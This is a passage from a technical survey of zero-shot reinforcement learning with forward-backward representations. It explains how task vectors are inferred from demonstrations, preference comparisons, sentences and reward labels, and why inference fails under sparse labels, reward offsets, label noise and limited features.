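Methods that were sensitive to order didn't always do better. Feature matching and Bellman matching use more of the information in the demonstration than averaging does, but they depend on the accuracy of F. Almost all of tracking's advantage came from the maze, where it scored 88.6% and averaging scored 69.9%. Three of the eight maze tasks involved moving in a loop, which probably favored tracking. In the other three environments, the two methods were within about two percentage points. Tracking's overall lead disappeared when the agent started from different positions than the demonstrator.

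The demonstrators in this experiment were TD3 agents, each trained on a fixed reward function. This suits the average, which also represents a demonstration by a fixed reward. Pirotta and colleagues therefore ran a second test in which the walker had to hold a sequence of yoga poses for 100 steps each. They used only tracking methods in this test because the others assume that the demonstrator follows a fixed policy.

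Averaging is popular largely because it is fast. It produced a policy in under five seconds, while behavioral cloning over z took a minute and Bellman matching took four minutes. Conventional imitation methods, which train a new policy for each demonstration, took 3 to 13 hours, and the best of them scored about the same as averaging.

### Inferring one goal from a demonstration

Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach (2026), in *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference*, treat a demonstration as evidence about a single goal state, since people often pass through many states only to reach one. During training, their agent sets itself goals, preferring states it has rarely visited, and learns a policy for reaching them. A second network learns from these attempts, whose goals are known, to infer a goal from states and actions. At test time, this network infers a goal from the demonstration,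 and the agent pursues it.

The inference follows Bayes' rule. The probability of a goal g, given a demonstration τ, is

p(g | τ) ∝ p(g) · exp(total reward of τ for goal g) / Z_g,

where p(g) is the probability of the goal before seeing the demonstration. Z_g adds up the exponentiated rewards of all possible trajectories, weighted by how likely the environment makes them, so it is large for goals that are easy to reach. A brief visit to a state that is hard to reach can therefore be stronger evidence than a long stay in an easy one. The network never computes Z_g explicitly, but learns its effect from the practice attempts. On the ring, an agent that wanted to be in state 1 would have stopped there, so the walk from 0 to 2 makes state 1 an unlikely goal.

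Wantlin and colleagues proved that averaging B, which lacks this correction, can select the wrong policy even if the FB agent is perfect. In the first state of their two-state example, the agent can either stay or try to move to the second state, which succeeds with probability ½. It can never leave the second state. The demonstrator always tries to move, but if later visits are discounted with γ = 0.5, it spends two thirds of the time in the first state. If the training data cover both states equally, the first state therefore gets the higher reward, and the imitator never tries to leave it.

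The example works only for γ below ⅔, but these agents typically use values near 1 (0.98 in one of the FB agents discussed below). Pirotta and colleagues' formula also doesn't discount the average. In practice, the error would mainly affect recordings that end soon after the demonstrator arrives, such as the sequence 0, 1, 2, 2, 2 on the ring.

In experiments with a robot arm that reaches for a point, another that pushes an object and a four-legged "ant", goal inference scored higher than FB imitation in every environment. When both agents took the last state of the demonstration as the goal, FB scored only a small fraction of what the new agent did. When the FB agent was given the goal inferred by the new method, it did better than with the average of B or the last state, but still not as well as the new agent. The difference is therefore partly due to the inference, with much of the rest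 due to the policies.

The setup favored goal inference. The demonstrators were themselves goal-reaching agents trained with a closely related algorithm. Wantlin and colleagues also trained the main FB baseline on data it collected itself, although FB agents usually learn from a large existing dataset. A version trained on the demonstrators' data also performed worse than goal inference. They used only one random seed for each type of policy.

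A single goal is a poor summary of some tasks. The last frame of a jump shows the ant back on the ground, and a ball thrown to a certain height is at that height only for a moment. For their agent to imitate running forward, jumping and flipping, Wantlin and colleagues had to extend the goal from a position on the floor to include the torso's height and its linear or angular velocity. With this extension, the agent came closer to the demonstrators' returns than FB did. But someone must choose these variables before training, and a goal still doesn't specify a route. If a demonstrator on the ring goes from 0 to 3 the long way round, perhaps to avoid state 1, an agent that correctly infers state 3 as the goal will go straight through state 1.

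### Comparing two clips

A user may find it easier to say which of two clips is better than to demonstrate the task. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, compute z from such comparisons. They use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a user prefers a clip increases with its total reward relative to the other's. They also assume that the reward is in the span of B. With b⁺ and b⁻ as the averages of B over the preferred and the rejected clip, the loss for one comparison is

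−log [ exp(zᵀC⁻¹b⁺) / (exp(zᵀC⁻¹b⁺) + exp(zᵀC⁻¹b⁻)) ].

The quantity zᵀC⁻¹b⁺ is the average reconstructed reward in the preferred clip, so minimizing the loss makes this average higher than the rejected clip's. The loss is convex in z, so the search cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. Since the loss uses only averages of B, the order of the states within a clip again makes no difference.

A single comparison can lead the agent to the wrong state. Suppose the user wants the agent in state 2, and prefers a clip of it standing there to a clip of it standing in state 0. If z has a fixed length, the loss is lowest when z points in the direction B(2) − B(0) = (−1, 1), which is the direction of state 3. The agent therefore goes to state 3, which neither clip showed, because turning z further from state 0 increases the difference between the two clips' rewards. If the user also prefers state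 2 to state 4, the errors from the two comparisons cancel and z points to state 2.

Yang and colleagues tried the alternative of training a reward model on the comparisons and using its predictions as labels. On two walker tasks, the predicted rewards clustered in the middle of the range, and the agent did much worse than with the true rewards.

The direct search had mixed results. Yang and colleagues gave the agent 2,000 comparisons, which a program generated from the true returns. The table shows average returns over four tasks in each environment, where the maximum is roughly 1,000. The last column gives the returns of an FB agent that had 10,000 true reward labels.

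| Environment | Search for z only | Search and fine-tuning | True reward labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 533 | 763 | 720 |
| Quadruped | 663 | 847 | 562 |
| Point-mass maze | 69 | 571 | 399 |

Comparisons alone were enough for the quadruped but were almost useless in the maze. Yang and colleagues suggest that the search can find a vector far from those of the clips, so they also fine-tuned F, B and the policy on the comparisons. This produced most of their best results, but it is further training, which zero-shot reinforcement learning is supposed to avoid. The fine-tuned agent lost only about 10% of its quadruped score when the number of comparisons fell from 2,000 to 200, and it still outperformed other preference-based methods when 20% of the comparisons were wrong. It failed at one of the maze's four goals, with a return of 6, which Yang and colleagues attribute mainly to how few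 visits to that corner the training data contained.

### From a sentence to a task vector

FB agents have no built-in connection to language. Sikchi, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLZero*, supply one by turning a sentence into a demonstration:

1. **Imagine.** A video model generates frames of the agent carrying out the instruction.
2. **Project.** An image-matching model finds the most similar real observation in the agent's past data for each frame, using a few preceding frames to capture motion. The dataset also contains the full physical state for that observation.
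3. **Imitate.** The average of the features over these states gives the task vector.

Sikchi and colleagues tested RLZero on 25 instructions, such as "do lunges" and "walk using three legs", across four simulated bodies, with five runs per instruction. No true reward exists for such instructions, so they used GPT-4o to compare each video with one of a baseline agent trained on rewards from an image-language model. RLZero won 83.2% of the comparisons (104 of 125). GenRL, which uses the same kind of generated video but trains a new policy for every instruction, won 76.8% (96 of 125). The difference is small, but GenRL took three to five hours per instruction, while RLZero took about 25 seconds, most of it spent finding matching observations.

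Each step can introduce errors. The video model failed to generate a kick for the walker and was sensitive to the wording of the instruction. The matching model sometimes responded to the background instead of the body, and confused parts that look alike, such as the walker's head and legs. On the ring, if the imagined frames show states 0, 1 and 2 but the matching model wrongly matches the frame of state 2 to state 6, on the opposite side, the average vector points to state 0, and an agent that starts there doesn't move.

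The third step discards the order of the frames, as averaging a demonstration always does. This matters little for "lie down" but more for an instruction with a beginning and an end. Sikchi and colleagues also used real videos, including YouTube clips, instead of imagined ones. They compared RLZero with an imitation method that trains a separate policy for each clip. RLZero won 80% of the comparisons on a two-dimensional humanoid and all of those with Meta Motivo. All ten clips for the two-dimensional humanoid showed a pose, so the order of their frames didn't matter.

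Skipping the video makes the process simpler but less accurate. Sikchi and colleagues trained a small network to map an instruction directly to a task vector. On the walker's seven instructions, this network won 65.7% of comparisons, compared with 91.4% for the full method, and it won only one of five for "run like a human". The full method also lets a user inspect the imagined video and the matched observations before the agent moves, which a task vector alone does not allow.

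## Too few labels and too few rewarded states

Correct reward labels can still produce the wrong task vector if the sample contains no rewarded state or comes mostly from one part of the environment. This can happen even when the reward is in the span of the features. The agent gives no sign of the error, because it receives a vector of the usual length and acts on it as it would on any other.

### The chance of missing the goal

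Suppose one state in 1,000 carries a reward and the user labels 1,000 states at random. The sample contains one rewarded state on average, but there is a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that it contains none. It takes about 3,000 labels to be 95% sure of including at least one. With 10,000 labels, the chance of including none falls to about one in 22,000, but if rewarded states are ten times rarer, it is 37% again. Consecutive frames from a recording are worse than random draws, because 1,000 frames of a robot standing in a corner contain little more information than one.

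If every label is zero, the task vector is zero too, and an implementation can check for that. Missing only some of the rewarded states is harder to notice because the task vector looks normal. Suppose two places each make up a thousandth of the data, and one has a reward of 1 while the other has a reward of 2. With 1,000 labels, there is a 23% chance that the sample includes the place with the smaller reward and misses the other, in which case the agent goes to the place with the smaller reward.

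Such rewards are common in benchmarks. In the sparse-reward environments that Nakshbandi describes, fewer than 1% of transitions have a nonzero reward, so a standard set of 10,000 labels contains fewer than 100 nonzero rewards. Tasks whose rewards vary across all states need fewer labels. When Rupf and colleagues gave their agent randomly drawn labels in advance for simulated cheetah tasks, its initial performance rose quickly with the number of labels.

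### Perfect fits that are wrong

With fewer independent labels than features, many task vectors fit the labels exactly. On the ring, suppose the true reward is cos(2πs/8), which is in the span of the features and highest at state 0. The user labels only state 1, with its correct reward of 0.71. The shortest task vector that fits this label is z = (0.5, 0.5). With this vector, the agent goes to state 1 and stays there, earning 0.71 per step instead of the 1 it could earn at state 0. A second exact label from any state except 1 or the opposite state, 5, would determine the correct task vector.

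Two labels are enough here only because the reward is in the span. Now let the user want the agent to go to state 0, with a reward of 1 there and 0 elsewhere. This reward is outside the span, but least squares still gives the right policy when the user labels all eight states once. With labels for states 0 and 1 only, it has to satisfy two equations:

φ(0)ᵀz = z₁ = 1

φ(1)ᵀz = 0.71z₁ + 0.71z₂ = 0

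The solution is z = (1, −1), which fits both labels with zero error.

| State | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reconstructed, least squares | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1.41 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Reconstructed, FB average | 1 | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 | −1 | −0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |

The agent stays at state 7, where it predicts a reward of 1.41 per step but earns 0. It leaves the goal even when it starts there. A smooth wave that drops from 1 to 0 between states 0 and 1 must be falling steeply there, so its peak must lie on the other side of state 0.

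No calculation on these two labels could reveal the mistake, because a user whose true reward was the one in the middle row would have provided the same labels, and for that user state 7 is the best state. Flagging any predicted reward above the highest label would also flag correct inferences. In the earlier example with labels of 0.71 and 0 at states 1 and 2, the agent correctly predicted a reward of 1 at state 0, which nobody had labeled.

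The forward-backward average gives the right answer in this case. With the cosine and sine as B, it is half of B(0), or (0.5, 0), which points to state 0 and, since φ is 2B, reproduces the reward of 1 there. The average succeeds because a label of 0 adds nothing to the sum. The six missing labels would all have been 0, so labeling all eight states would have given the same direction.

### Uneven labels

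Task inference can still fail when every state is labeled, if some states appear much more often than others. Suppose the labels come from a log in which the agent spent much of its time at state 1, so that state appears ten times and the other seven appear once each. All 17 labels are correct. Least squares gives z = (0.16, −0.09), with a reconstructed reward of 0.16 at state 0 and 0.18 at state 7, so the agent again stops one step from the goal. The zero label at state 1 counts ten times in the squared error, so the fit lowers the reconstructed reward there and is less accurate at other states.

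The repetition matters only because this reward is outside the span. No vector fits all the labels, so how often each label appears determines where the fit has larger errors. People rarely collect labels evenly. A robot's log contains many frames of the robot standing near its starting point, and a person choosing images to label may prefer those that are easy to judge.

### Why a constant can change the task

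Adding a constant to every reward does not change which policy is best. *Reward Centering* (2024) explains that in ordinary reinforcement learning, a large constant can still slow learning, because errors in estimating it can hide the small differences between actions.

In task inference, adding an offset to the rewards can change which goal the agent pursues. This happened with least squares in the earlier example with three labeled states, and it can also happen with the FB average. In the example with two labeled states, if "reach state 0" is written as a reward of 0 at the goal and −1 everywhere else, the labels become 0 and −1. The FB average is then (−0.35, −0.35), which points to state 5, and least squares gives (0, −1.41), which points to state 6. Each agent predicts a positive reward where it settles, although no state in the task has a reward above 0.

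| Constant added to the original task | Labels for states 0 and 1 | Least squares goes to | FB average goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 and −1 | state 6 | state 5 |
| 0 | 1 and 0 | state 7 | state 0 |
| +1 | 2 and 1 | state 0 | state 0 |

To see where the change comes from, add a constant c to every label. The least-squares vector changes by c·u, where

u = E[φφᵀ]⁻¹ E[φ]

is the vector that best reproduces a reward of 1 in every labeled state. If the labels cover the ring evenly, the cosines and sines average to zero, so u = 0 and the constant disappears. With labels for states 0 and 1 only, u = (1, 0.41). This reproduces a reward of 1 at both of them, but it does so with a wave that peaks halfway between them and is negative on the far side of the ring. A positive constant therefore attracts the agent to the states that the user happened to label, and a negative one drives it away. The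 FB average changes by c times the average of B over the labeled states, which has the same effect here.

A constant is also harmless if the features can reproduce it exactly in every state, because it then adds the same reward everywhere. It does harm in the intermediate case, where the features can fit it on the labeled states but not elsewhere.

The effect also appears outside toy examples. Bagatella, Pirotta and colleagues (2025), in *TD-JEPA*, added 1 to every reward during task inference on OGBench and found this significantly improved performance. They don't report scores without the shift, so the size of the effect is unknown. In a task where the reward is 0 at the goal and −1 elsewhere, adding 1 makes nearly all the labels zero.

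Subtracting the average from both the labels and the features before fitting would remove the influence of any offset, but on the ring it would leave only the information that state 0 is better than state 1 by 1. The shortest vector that fits this difference points halfway between states 6 and 7. Centering would therefore give the same wrong answer for all three rows of the table.

### How label noise enters the task vector

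With noisy labels, least squares partly fits the noise. Nakshbandi gives an exact formula for the resulting error. Suppose each of the N labels equals the true reward plus an independent random error with variance σ². Then the expected squared gap between true and reconstructed reward, averaged over the labeled states, is

(1/N) ‖(I − P) r‖² + σ²·rank/N.

P projects onto the rewards that the features can produce on the labeled states, so the approximation term on the left is the part of the reward that no z can reproduce. The other term is the variance from fitting noise. The rank is the number of independent directions among the features of the labeled states, which is normally d when N is at least d. Ten times as many labels reduce the variance term tenfold, while the approximation term levels off at a value that depends on the features.

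This formula covers only the labeled states. In the two-label example, both terms are zero because the labels contain no noise and the features can fit any two numbers, yet the agent goes to the wrong place. Its behavior depends on the error in the states it could visit. If the features follow a normal distribution and the reward is in their span, that error is σ²·d/(N − d − 1), by a standard result. With 50 features, the two errors compare as follows, in multiples of σ².

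| Labels | Error in labeled states | Error in new states |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.83 | 5.6 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.050 | 0.053 |
| 10,000 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |

With 60 labels for 50 features, the reconstructed reward in a new state is much less accurate than a single noisy label would be. The labels barely determine the weights, so the fit uses large weights to match the noise in particular labels, and these weights produce large errors in other states. Nakshbandi warns of this instability when there are only slightly more labels than features.

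Even enough labels can have the same effect if they come from similar states. Let the true reward on the ring again be cos(2πs/8), with labels for states 0 and 2. The label for state 2 can be off by up to 0.41 before the agent chooses a state other than 0. If the labels are for states 0 and 1 instead, the label for state 1 can be off by only 0.29. Either error turns the task vector by 22.5 degrees. On a ring of 1,000 states, with labels for two neighbors, an error of 0.0026 would turn it by the same angle.

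In simulation the labels are usually exact, so σ is zero, but the task vector z can still depend on which states are randomly sampled. If part of the reward is outside the span, that part varies from state to state and affects the fit much like noise.

A penalty on the length of z, such as the one Rupf and colleagues use, reduces the instability. In the example with labels of 1 and 0, adding ‖z‖² to the sum of squared errors changes the vector from (1, −1) to (0.43, −0.14), and the agent goes to state 0. A very strong penalty would make the vector point in the same direction as the FB average, so the penalty is also vulnerable to reward offsets, as that average is. With labels of 0 and −1, the penalty sends the agent to state 5 instead of state 6, even farther from the goal.

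### A reward signal that is too diffuse

More labels help only to the extent that a lack of labels causes the failure. Nakshbandi investigated a different cause with TD-JEPA, a method by Bagatella and colleagues. TD-JEPA learns its features by predicting the features of states that each policy will visit later. It has one network for describing the agent's situation and another for tasks. The task network's 50 outputs serve as φ, and least squares gives the task vector as usual.

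According to Nakshbandi, these features spread the information about any one reward thinly over all 50 numbers. Many of the numbers track things unrelated to the current task, but least squares still gives each of them a weight. The reconstructed reward then differs too little between the goal and its surroundings. In a maze, it stays high across the whole room that contains the goal, so it helps the agent find the room but not the exact spot.

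The ring has a mild version of this problem. With 1,000 states and the same two features, a reconstructed reward that is 1 at the goal is 0.99998 one step away and 0.998 ten steps away. An exact agent would still find the peak, but a neural network with small errors in its value estimates might not.

Nakshbandi's remedy, Sparse-TD-JEPA, adds an ℓ1 penalty to the training loss and leaves task inference unchanged. It rescales each state's feature vector to length √50, sums the absolute values of its 50 entries, and penalizes the average of these sums. The rescaling prevents the network from lowering the penalty by shrinking all its outputs. The sum ranges from about 7.1, when only one entry is nonzero, to 50, when all entries have the same absolute value, so the penalty favors vectors with a few large entries. Penalizing the sum of squares would have no effect, because the rescaling fixes that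 sum at 50.

Nakshbandi tested the change on 65 tasks in 13 domains.

| | TD-JEPA | Sparse-TD-JEPA |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Control, average return (20 tasks) | 661 | 714 |
| OGBench, average success rate (45 tasks) | 38.0% | 48.4% |
| Quadruped | 691 | 801 |
| Medium maze, combining pieces of recorded paths | 61.6% | 79.6% |
| Moving a single cube | 34.2% | 46.0% |

The average improved in all 13 domains, but other features remained much better for some tasks. BYOL-γ, which predicts features along the recorded paths, reached 79.4% with the single cube. In a maze with low-quality exploration data, FB solved 51.6% of tasks, compared with 26.6% for Sparse-TD-JEPA.

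The comparison may also favor the new method. The scores for all eight earlier methods match those of Bagatella and colleagues after rounding, which suggests that Nakshbandi reused them. On DeepMind Control, Bagatella and colleagues trained for 2 million steps and chose one configuration per domain. Nakshbandi trained for 3 million and describes keeping the best configuration for each random seed, which tends to raise the average. On OGBench both used 1 million steps, so training length doesn't explain the gain there. But scores for the same method can differ between research groups. Tu and colleagues report 32.6% for TD-JEPA with least squares on the same OGBench domains, 5.4 points below the figure in the table. That difference is about half of the gain that Nakshbandi attributes to the penalty.

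### What more labels did not fix

To test the diagnosis, Nakshbandi measured how closely the reconstructed reward tracked progress on the task, using R², the share of the variation that a straight line can account for. Progress meant distance to the goal on OGBench and the true reward on DeepMind Control. The number of labels rose in tenfold steps from 10,000 to the size of the full dataset. For each number, Nakshbandi drew 20 new sets of labels and refitted z each time.

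The gap between the sparse and the original features stayed roughly constant as the number of labels increased. The sparse features tracked progress significantly better across nearly the whole range in six of nine domains. In a large maze they also did better, but not significantly, and in a button puzzle neither version tracked progress at all. By the formula for the inference error, a gap due to variance should shrink tenfold with each tenfold increase in labels, while a gap due to the approximation term should persist. Nakshbandi therefore attributes the sparse features' advantage to what they can represent.

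This result is good evidence that a shortage of labels does not explain the weaker signal at the usual label counts. If the original features had only picked up chance correlations with a few rewarded states, hundreds of thousands of additional labels would have removed most of the problem. Nakshbandi's own diagnosis includes such chance correlations, so the result also corrects that part of it.

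However, the test could hardly have shown that variance matters. With 50 features and 10,000 labels, the variance term is already down to 0.5% of σ², and the labels in these simulations are exact. Nakshbandi left out smaller label counts to avoid the unstable range, so the finding doesn't apply to a user who has labeled 200 images by hand. The test also measured only whether the reconstructed reward followed a line more closely with more labels, not whether the agents succeeded more often.

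It is also unclear why sparse features would represent rewards better. Nakshbandi proved that rotating a fixed set of features, which can make their vectors sparser, changes neither the reconstructed reward nor the policy. On the ring, rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives state 1 a feature vector with one nonzero entry and state 0 a vector with two, but the agent still goes to the same place when given the same labels. The penalty can help only by leading training to a different set of features. The proofs don't explain why those features would suit mazes and walking robots better, which is an empirical question.

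The evidence for a connection to behavior comes from a few recorded episodes. In two, the agent with the original features circled near its starting point until time ran out. In another, it reached the area around the goal but wandered back and forth without stopping there. The agent with sparse features reached the goal in all three. Nakshbandi presents these episodes as illustrations and treats the R² results as the main evidence.

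### More features, fewer successes

If two features are too few for many tasks, an agent can be trained with hundreds. Tu and colleagues trained separate agents with 25 to 1,000 features to steer the simulated ant through a medium-sized OGBench maze, keeping the number of labels fixed at 10,000. The features came from HILP, a method that arranges states so that the distance between two states' feature vectors reflects how long it takes to get from one to the other.

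| Features | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels per feature | 400 | 200 | 100 | 50 | 20 | 10 |
| Success rate with least squares | 70.9% | 74.3% | 59.2% | 25.3% | 9.2% | 22.0% |

Success peaked at 50 features and fell to 9.2% at 500. Variance is a plausible cause of the drop, because more weights had to be estimated from the same labels, and the variance term grows tenfold over that range.

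But it grows only from 0.5% to 5% of σ², and with 20 labels per feature the fit is far from the range where labels barely outnumber features. If variance were the only cause, 1,000 features should do worse than 500, but success recovered to 22.0%. That recovery is uncertain, since Tu and colleagues used three random seeds and the results varied more at 1,000 features than at 500.

The other possible cause of the drop is the features themselves. A larger set can represent rewards at least as well as a smaller one if it contains the smaller one, but Tu and colleagues trained each set separately, so the 500 features need not include anything equivalent to the 50. They interpret the drop this way, noting that more capacity does not guarantee a better representation.

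However, BLS, an inference method that Tu and colleagues propose, succeeded in 79.6% to 87.7% of trials at every size using the same features and labels. So even with 500 features, the agent had a policy that could reach the goals, and the labels contained enough information to find it, but least squares produced a different vector.

Variance and poor features could also have worked together. The formula for the variance term holds regardless of how much each feature varies, but the weights depend strongly on it. If one feature varies a hundred times less than another, the same noise in the labels changes its weight a hundred times more. This barely affects the reconstructed reward, because the feature is nearly constant, but the policy network takes the weights as input. A set of 500 features may well contain many directions with this little variation, and after rescaling they could dominate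 the task vector. Tu and colleagues did not test this.

Repeating the experiment with 500 features and 100,000 labels would help separate the explanations. The variance term would then be as small as it was with 50 features and 10,000 labels. If success returned to about 74%, sampling error would be the main cause. If it stayed near 9%, the cause would be the features or the use of squared error to choose z. The existing results make the second outcome more likely, but they come from one maze and one kind of feature.

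## Rewards the features cannot express

Even if a user labels every state once with its true reward, least squares can only return a reward of the form φ(s)ᵀz. It returns the one with the smallest average squared distance from the true reward, called the projection of the true reward onto the span of the features. The remaining difference is the projection error, which more labels don't reduce.

This remainder is uncorrelated with every feature, because the least-squares condition rearranges to E[φ(s)(r(s) − φ(s)ᵀz)] = 0. Two rewards that differ only by such a remainder give the same task vector, so the agent behaves identically for both.

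### Three tasks on the ring

With the sine and cosine as features and one correct label per state, z is a quarter of the sum of r(s)φ(s) over the eight states. The table shows the reconstructed reward for three tasks in which a goal has reward 1, a hazard −1, and every other state 0.

| State | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals at 0 and 2 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.35 | −0.25 | 0 |
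| Goals at 0 and 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Goal at 0, hazard at 1 | 0.07 | −0.07 | −0.18 | −0.18 | −0.07 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

With goals at states 0 and 2, z = (0.25, 0.25), which points to state 1. The agent settles there and earns nothing. Even if it starts at state 0, where staying would give a discounted return of 10 with γ = 0.9, it moves away from the goal. A user who wanted the agent in state 1, and gave only that state a reward of 1.41, would get the same vector.

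The size of the projection error doesn't show whether the agent will fail. The features account for 25% of the mean squared reward both in this task, where the agent goes to the wrong state, and when state 0 is the only goal and the agent behaves perfectly.

Goals at states 0 and 4 cancel, so z = 0 and the agent has no reason to prefer any action. As with the faulty sensor, a label of 0.001 at state 2 would then be enough to send the agent there. Sampling states at random would help, because one of the two goals would almost certainly appear more often than the other among 10,000 samples, and the agent would go to that one.

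With a goal at 0 and a hazard at 1, z = (0.07, −0.18), which points halfway between states 6 and 7. The penalty pushes the peak of the wave away from both the hazard and the goal. An agent that starts at state 0 moves to state 7 and stays there. One that starts at state 2 walks through the hazard, crosses the goal and also stops at state 7, for a return of −1 + 0.9 = −0.1. It would have earned 8 by stopping at the goal. A penalty below 0.41 would do no harm, because the reconstructed reward would still peak at state 0.

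Adding more features eventually solves all three tasks. The natural next ones are the sine and cosine that complete two waves around the ring, then the pair that completes three.

| Task | Two features | Four features | Six features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals at 0 and 2 | settles at 1 | settles at 1 | settles at 0 or 2 |
| Goals at 0 and 4 | no preference | settles at 0 or 4 | settles at 0 or 4 |
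| Goal at 0, hazard at 1 | settles at 6 or 7 | settles at 7 | settles at 0 |

The second pair contributes nothing when the goals are at 0 and 2, because a wave that peaks at one of them is at its lowest at the other. Even six features, nearly as many as there are states, cannot express every reward. For example, a reward of 1 in even-numbered states and −1 in odd-numbered states gives z = 0.

### Why FB needs infinitely many dimensions

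The optimality theorem for forward-backward representations covers every bounded reward, but it requires an exact product FᵀB, which so few dimensions cannot provide.

Because z = E[r(s)B(s)] is linear in the reward, if a reward n gives z = 0, then so does −n, and the agent follows the same policy for both. But the best policy for −n is the worst for n, so one policy can be optimal for both only if all policies earn the same return. On the ring, this happens only when the reward is constant. With two features, z = 0 both for goals at 0 and 4 and for hazards at 0 and 4, even though these tasks call for different behavior.

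A continuous environment has infinitely many independent rewards, because a user can place goals in as many separate small regions as they like. Any finite d sends some nontrivial combination of these rewards to z = 0, so FB can cover every reward only with infinite d. Touati and colleagues point out that FB with finite d still has one advantage over successor features with hand-picked φ, because a designer can increase d without supplying new features.

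Which rewards get lost depends on the environment's dynamics. Touati and colleagues argue that a single step of a physical system barely changes the state, so a few dimensions describe that step poorly, but over many steps the details of where the agent started fade. A few dimensions can therefore capture much of the successor measure. For an agent on the ring that steps left, stays or steps right at random, with γ = 0.9, the sine and cosine account for 97% of the squared variation in the successor measure once its average is subtracted. An algorithm that minimizes squared error will keep this pair first. The other 3% contains everything that distinguishes a reward with goals at 0 and 4 from one with no goals.

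### Combinations and boundaries

This suggests that tasks with several goals are at risk in larger environments, because the projected reward may peak between the goals. Tasks that depend on sharp boundaries may also be at risk, because smooth features blur those boundaries.

Blurring a boundary in the reward is often harmless. If the reward on the ring is 1 in states 0 to 3 and 0 elsewhere, the reconstructed reward peaks at states 1 and 2, and the agent stays inside the region. Blurring becomes a problem when the best state is right next to a bad one, as it is for a robot that should stand as close as possible to a table without touching it. The ring task with a goal beside a hazard has the same structure.

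Restricting B's input to a few variables, as Touati and Ollivier did for Ms. Pac-Man, reduces how much B has to represent. With enough dimensions, B can then represent any function of those variables, including nonlinear ones. Touati and colleagues suspect that large problems will require some prior knowledge of this kind, although the agent then cannot express rewards that depend on other variables.

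### Variables the backward map never receives

BFM-Zero, the controller for the Unitree G1 humanoid, has this limitation. Swaminathan, Sood and colleagues (2026) point out in *Latent Jacobian Steer* that its backward map, B, receives only the robot's own state: its joint positions and velocities, and the positions, orientations and velocities of its body parts. The inputs don't include the angle of a door, the position of a cube or the force of a contact, so a reward that depends on these cannot be a function of B's inputs, however large d is.

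A user could still label states with such a reward, and the formula would produce a vector that encodes the average reward for each body state in the labeled data. Suppose the ring has a lamp with its switch at state 6, B receives only the agent's position, and the user rewards having the lamp on. If the lamp is usually on in the labeled data when the agent is near the switch, the average reward is highest there. The agent then goes to the switch and stays there, whether or not the lamp is on.

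An agent may be capable of a behavior even when its features cannot express the reward for it. Swaminathan and colleagues kept BFM-Zero's policy fixed and searched for task vectors in a simulator. They described each task as a sequence of physical effects, such as grasping a cube, carrying it to a door, pressing the handle with it and pushing the door open. Their method proposes a change to the joint targets, calculates which small change in the task vector z would roughly produce it, and simulates the result. It tests 1,024 candidates per decision and runs the best one for 20 control steps.

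| Task | Search over joint changes, converted to z | Direct search over z |
|---|---|---|
| Cross a hurdle | 3 of 10 runs | 1 of 10 runs |
| Lift a shutter and pass under it | 7 of 10 runs | 0 of 10 runs |
| Open a door while carrying a cube | 10 of 10 runs | 6 of 10 runs |

When Swaminathan and colleagues allowed retries and varied the simulated physics, their method completed all 30 runs. BFM-Zero had never trained with objects, yet its policies already contained useful movements that no reward prompt could have selected. But the search loses most of the advantages of task inference. It takes a minute or more, needs full access to the simulator's state, and returns a sequence of vectors for one situation instead of a policy the robot can reuse. The user must also define each effect carefully. The researchers inspected trial runs and revised definitions that allowed unintended solutions.

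I-BFM, by Han and colleagues, instead adds the missing variables before training. Its F and B receive the box's pose, velocity and displacement from the target, as well as each hand's position relative to the box and whether that hand is touching it. The policy also receives object and contact measurements, so it can respond when the box moves. Besides carrying boxes, the agent succeeded in 75.0% of pushing trials and 70.0% of kicking trials, compared with 42.0% and 1.3% for the best baseline.

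I-BFM needed more than the new variables. Its training also teaches the policy to aim for both the next state and a state eight steps ahead. When Han and colleagues replaced this with an average over the eight steps, the success rate for carrying fell from 94.3% to 51.0%. The designers also had to decide in advance which objects would matter. All the interaction data involve boxes, so I-BFM, like BFM-Zero, cannot express a reward on a door.

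### Objectives that no state reward captures

Adding features or variables does not help with an objective that isn't a sum of rewards over states. Tasks that depend on order are one example. Designers usually handle them by extending the state or by switching between task vectors, as Han and colleagues do for each phase of a carrying task.

Other objectives concern the whole distribution of visited states. Suppose the user wants the agent to spend equal time in all eight states of the ring. If one state has a higher reward than the rest, the best policy is to go there and stay. If all states have the same reward, every policy is equally good, including standing still. So no choice of eight rewards makes it better to keep moving around the ring than to stay in one state.

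An ordinary return is linear in the visits that the successor measure counts. *General utilities* allow any differentiable function of the visits, such as their entropy, which is highest when visits are spread evenly, or their similarity to the visits in a demonstration. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample with one state and two actions, where the user wants the agent to choose each action half the time. An FB agent picks the action with the highest value, so its family may contain only policies that always choose the same action.

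Soft FB, a variant of FB, adds a bonus for randomness to the value and selects actions with probabilities that increase exponentially with this adjusted value. It also uses the length of z, which other agents discard. At z = 0 the policy chooses among all actions at random, and it becomes deterministic as the length approaches 1. On the ring, z = 0 solves the equal-time task, since a random walk visits all eight states equally often in the long run.

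Bagatella and colleagues proved that, with exact training, Soft FB's family of policies contains one arbitrarily close to the best policy for any general utility. The proof doesn't provide a way to find that policy, and there is no longer a formula for z, so the agent has to try many vectors, use F and B to predict which states each policy would visit, and keep the best. Exact training still requires enough dimensions, so Soft FB widens the set of objectives without removing the projection error.

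### Which features to learn

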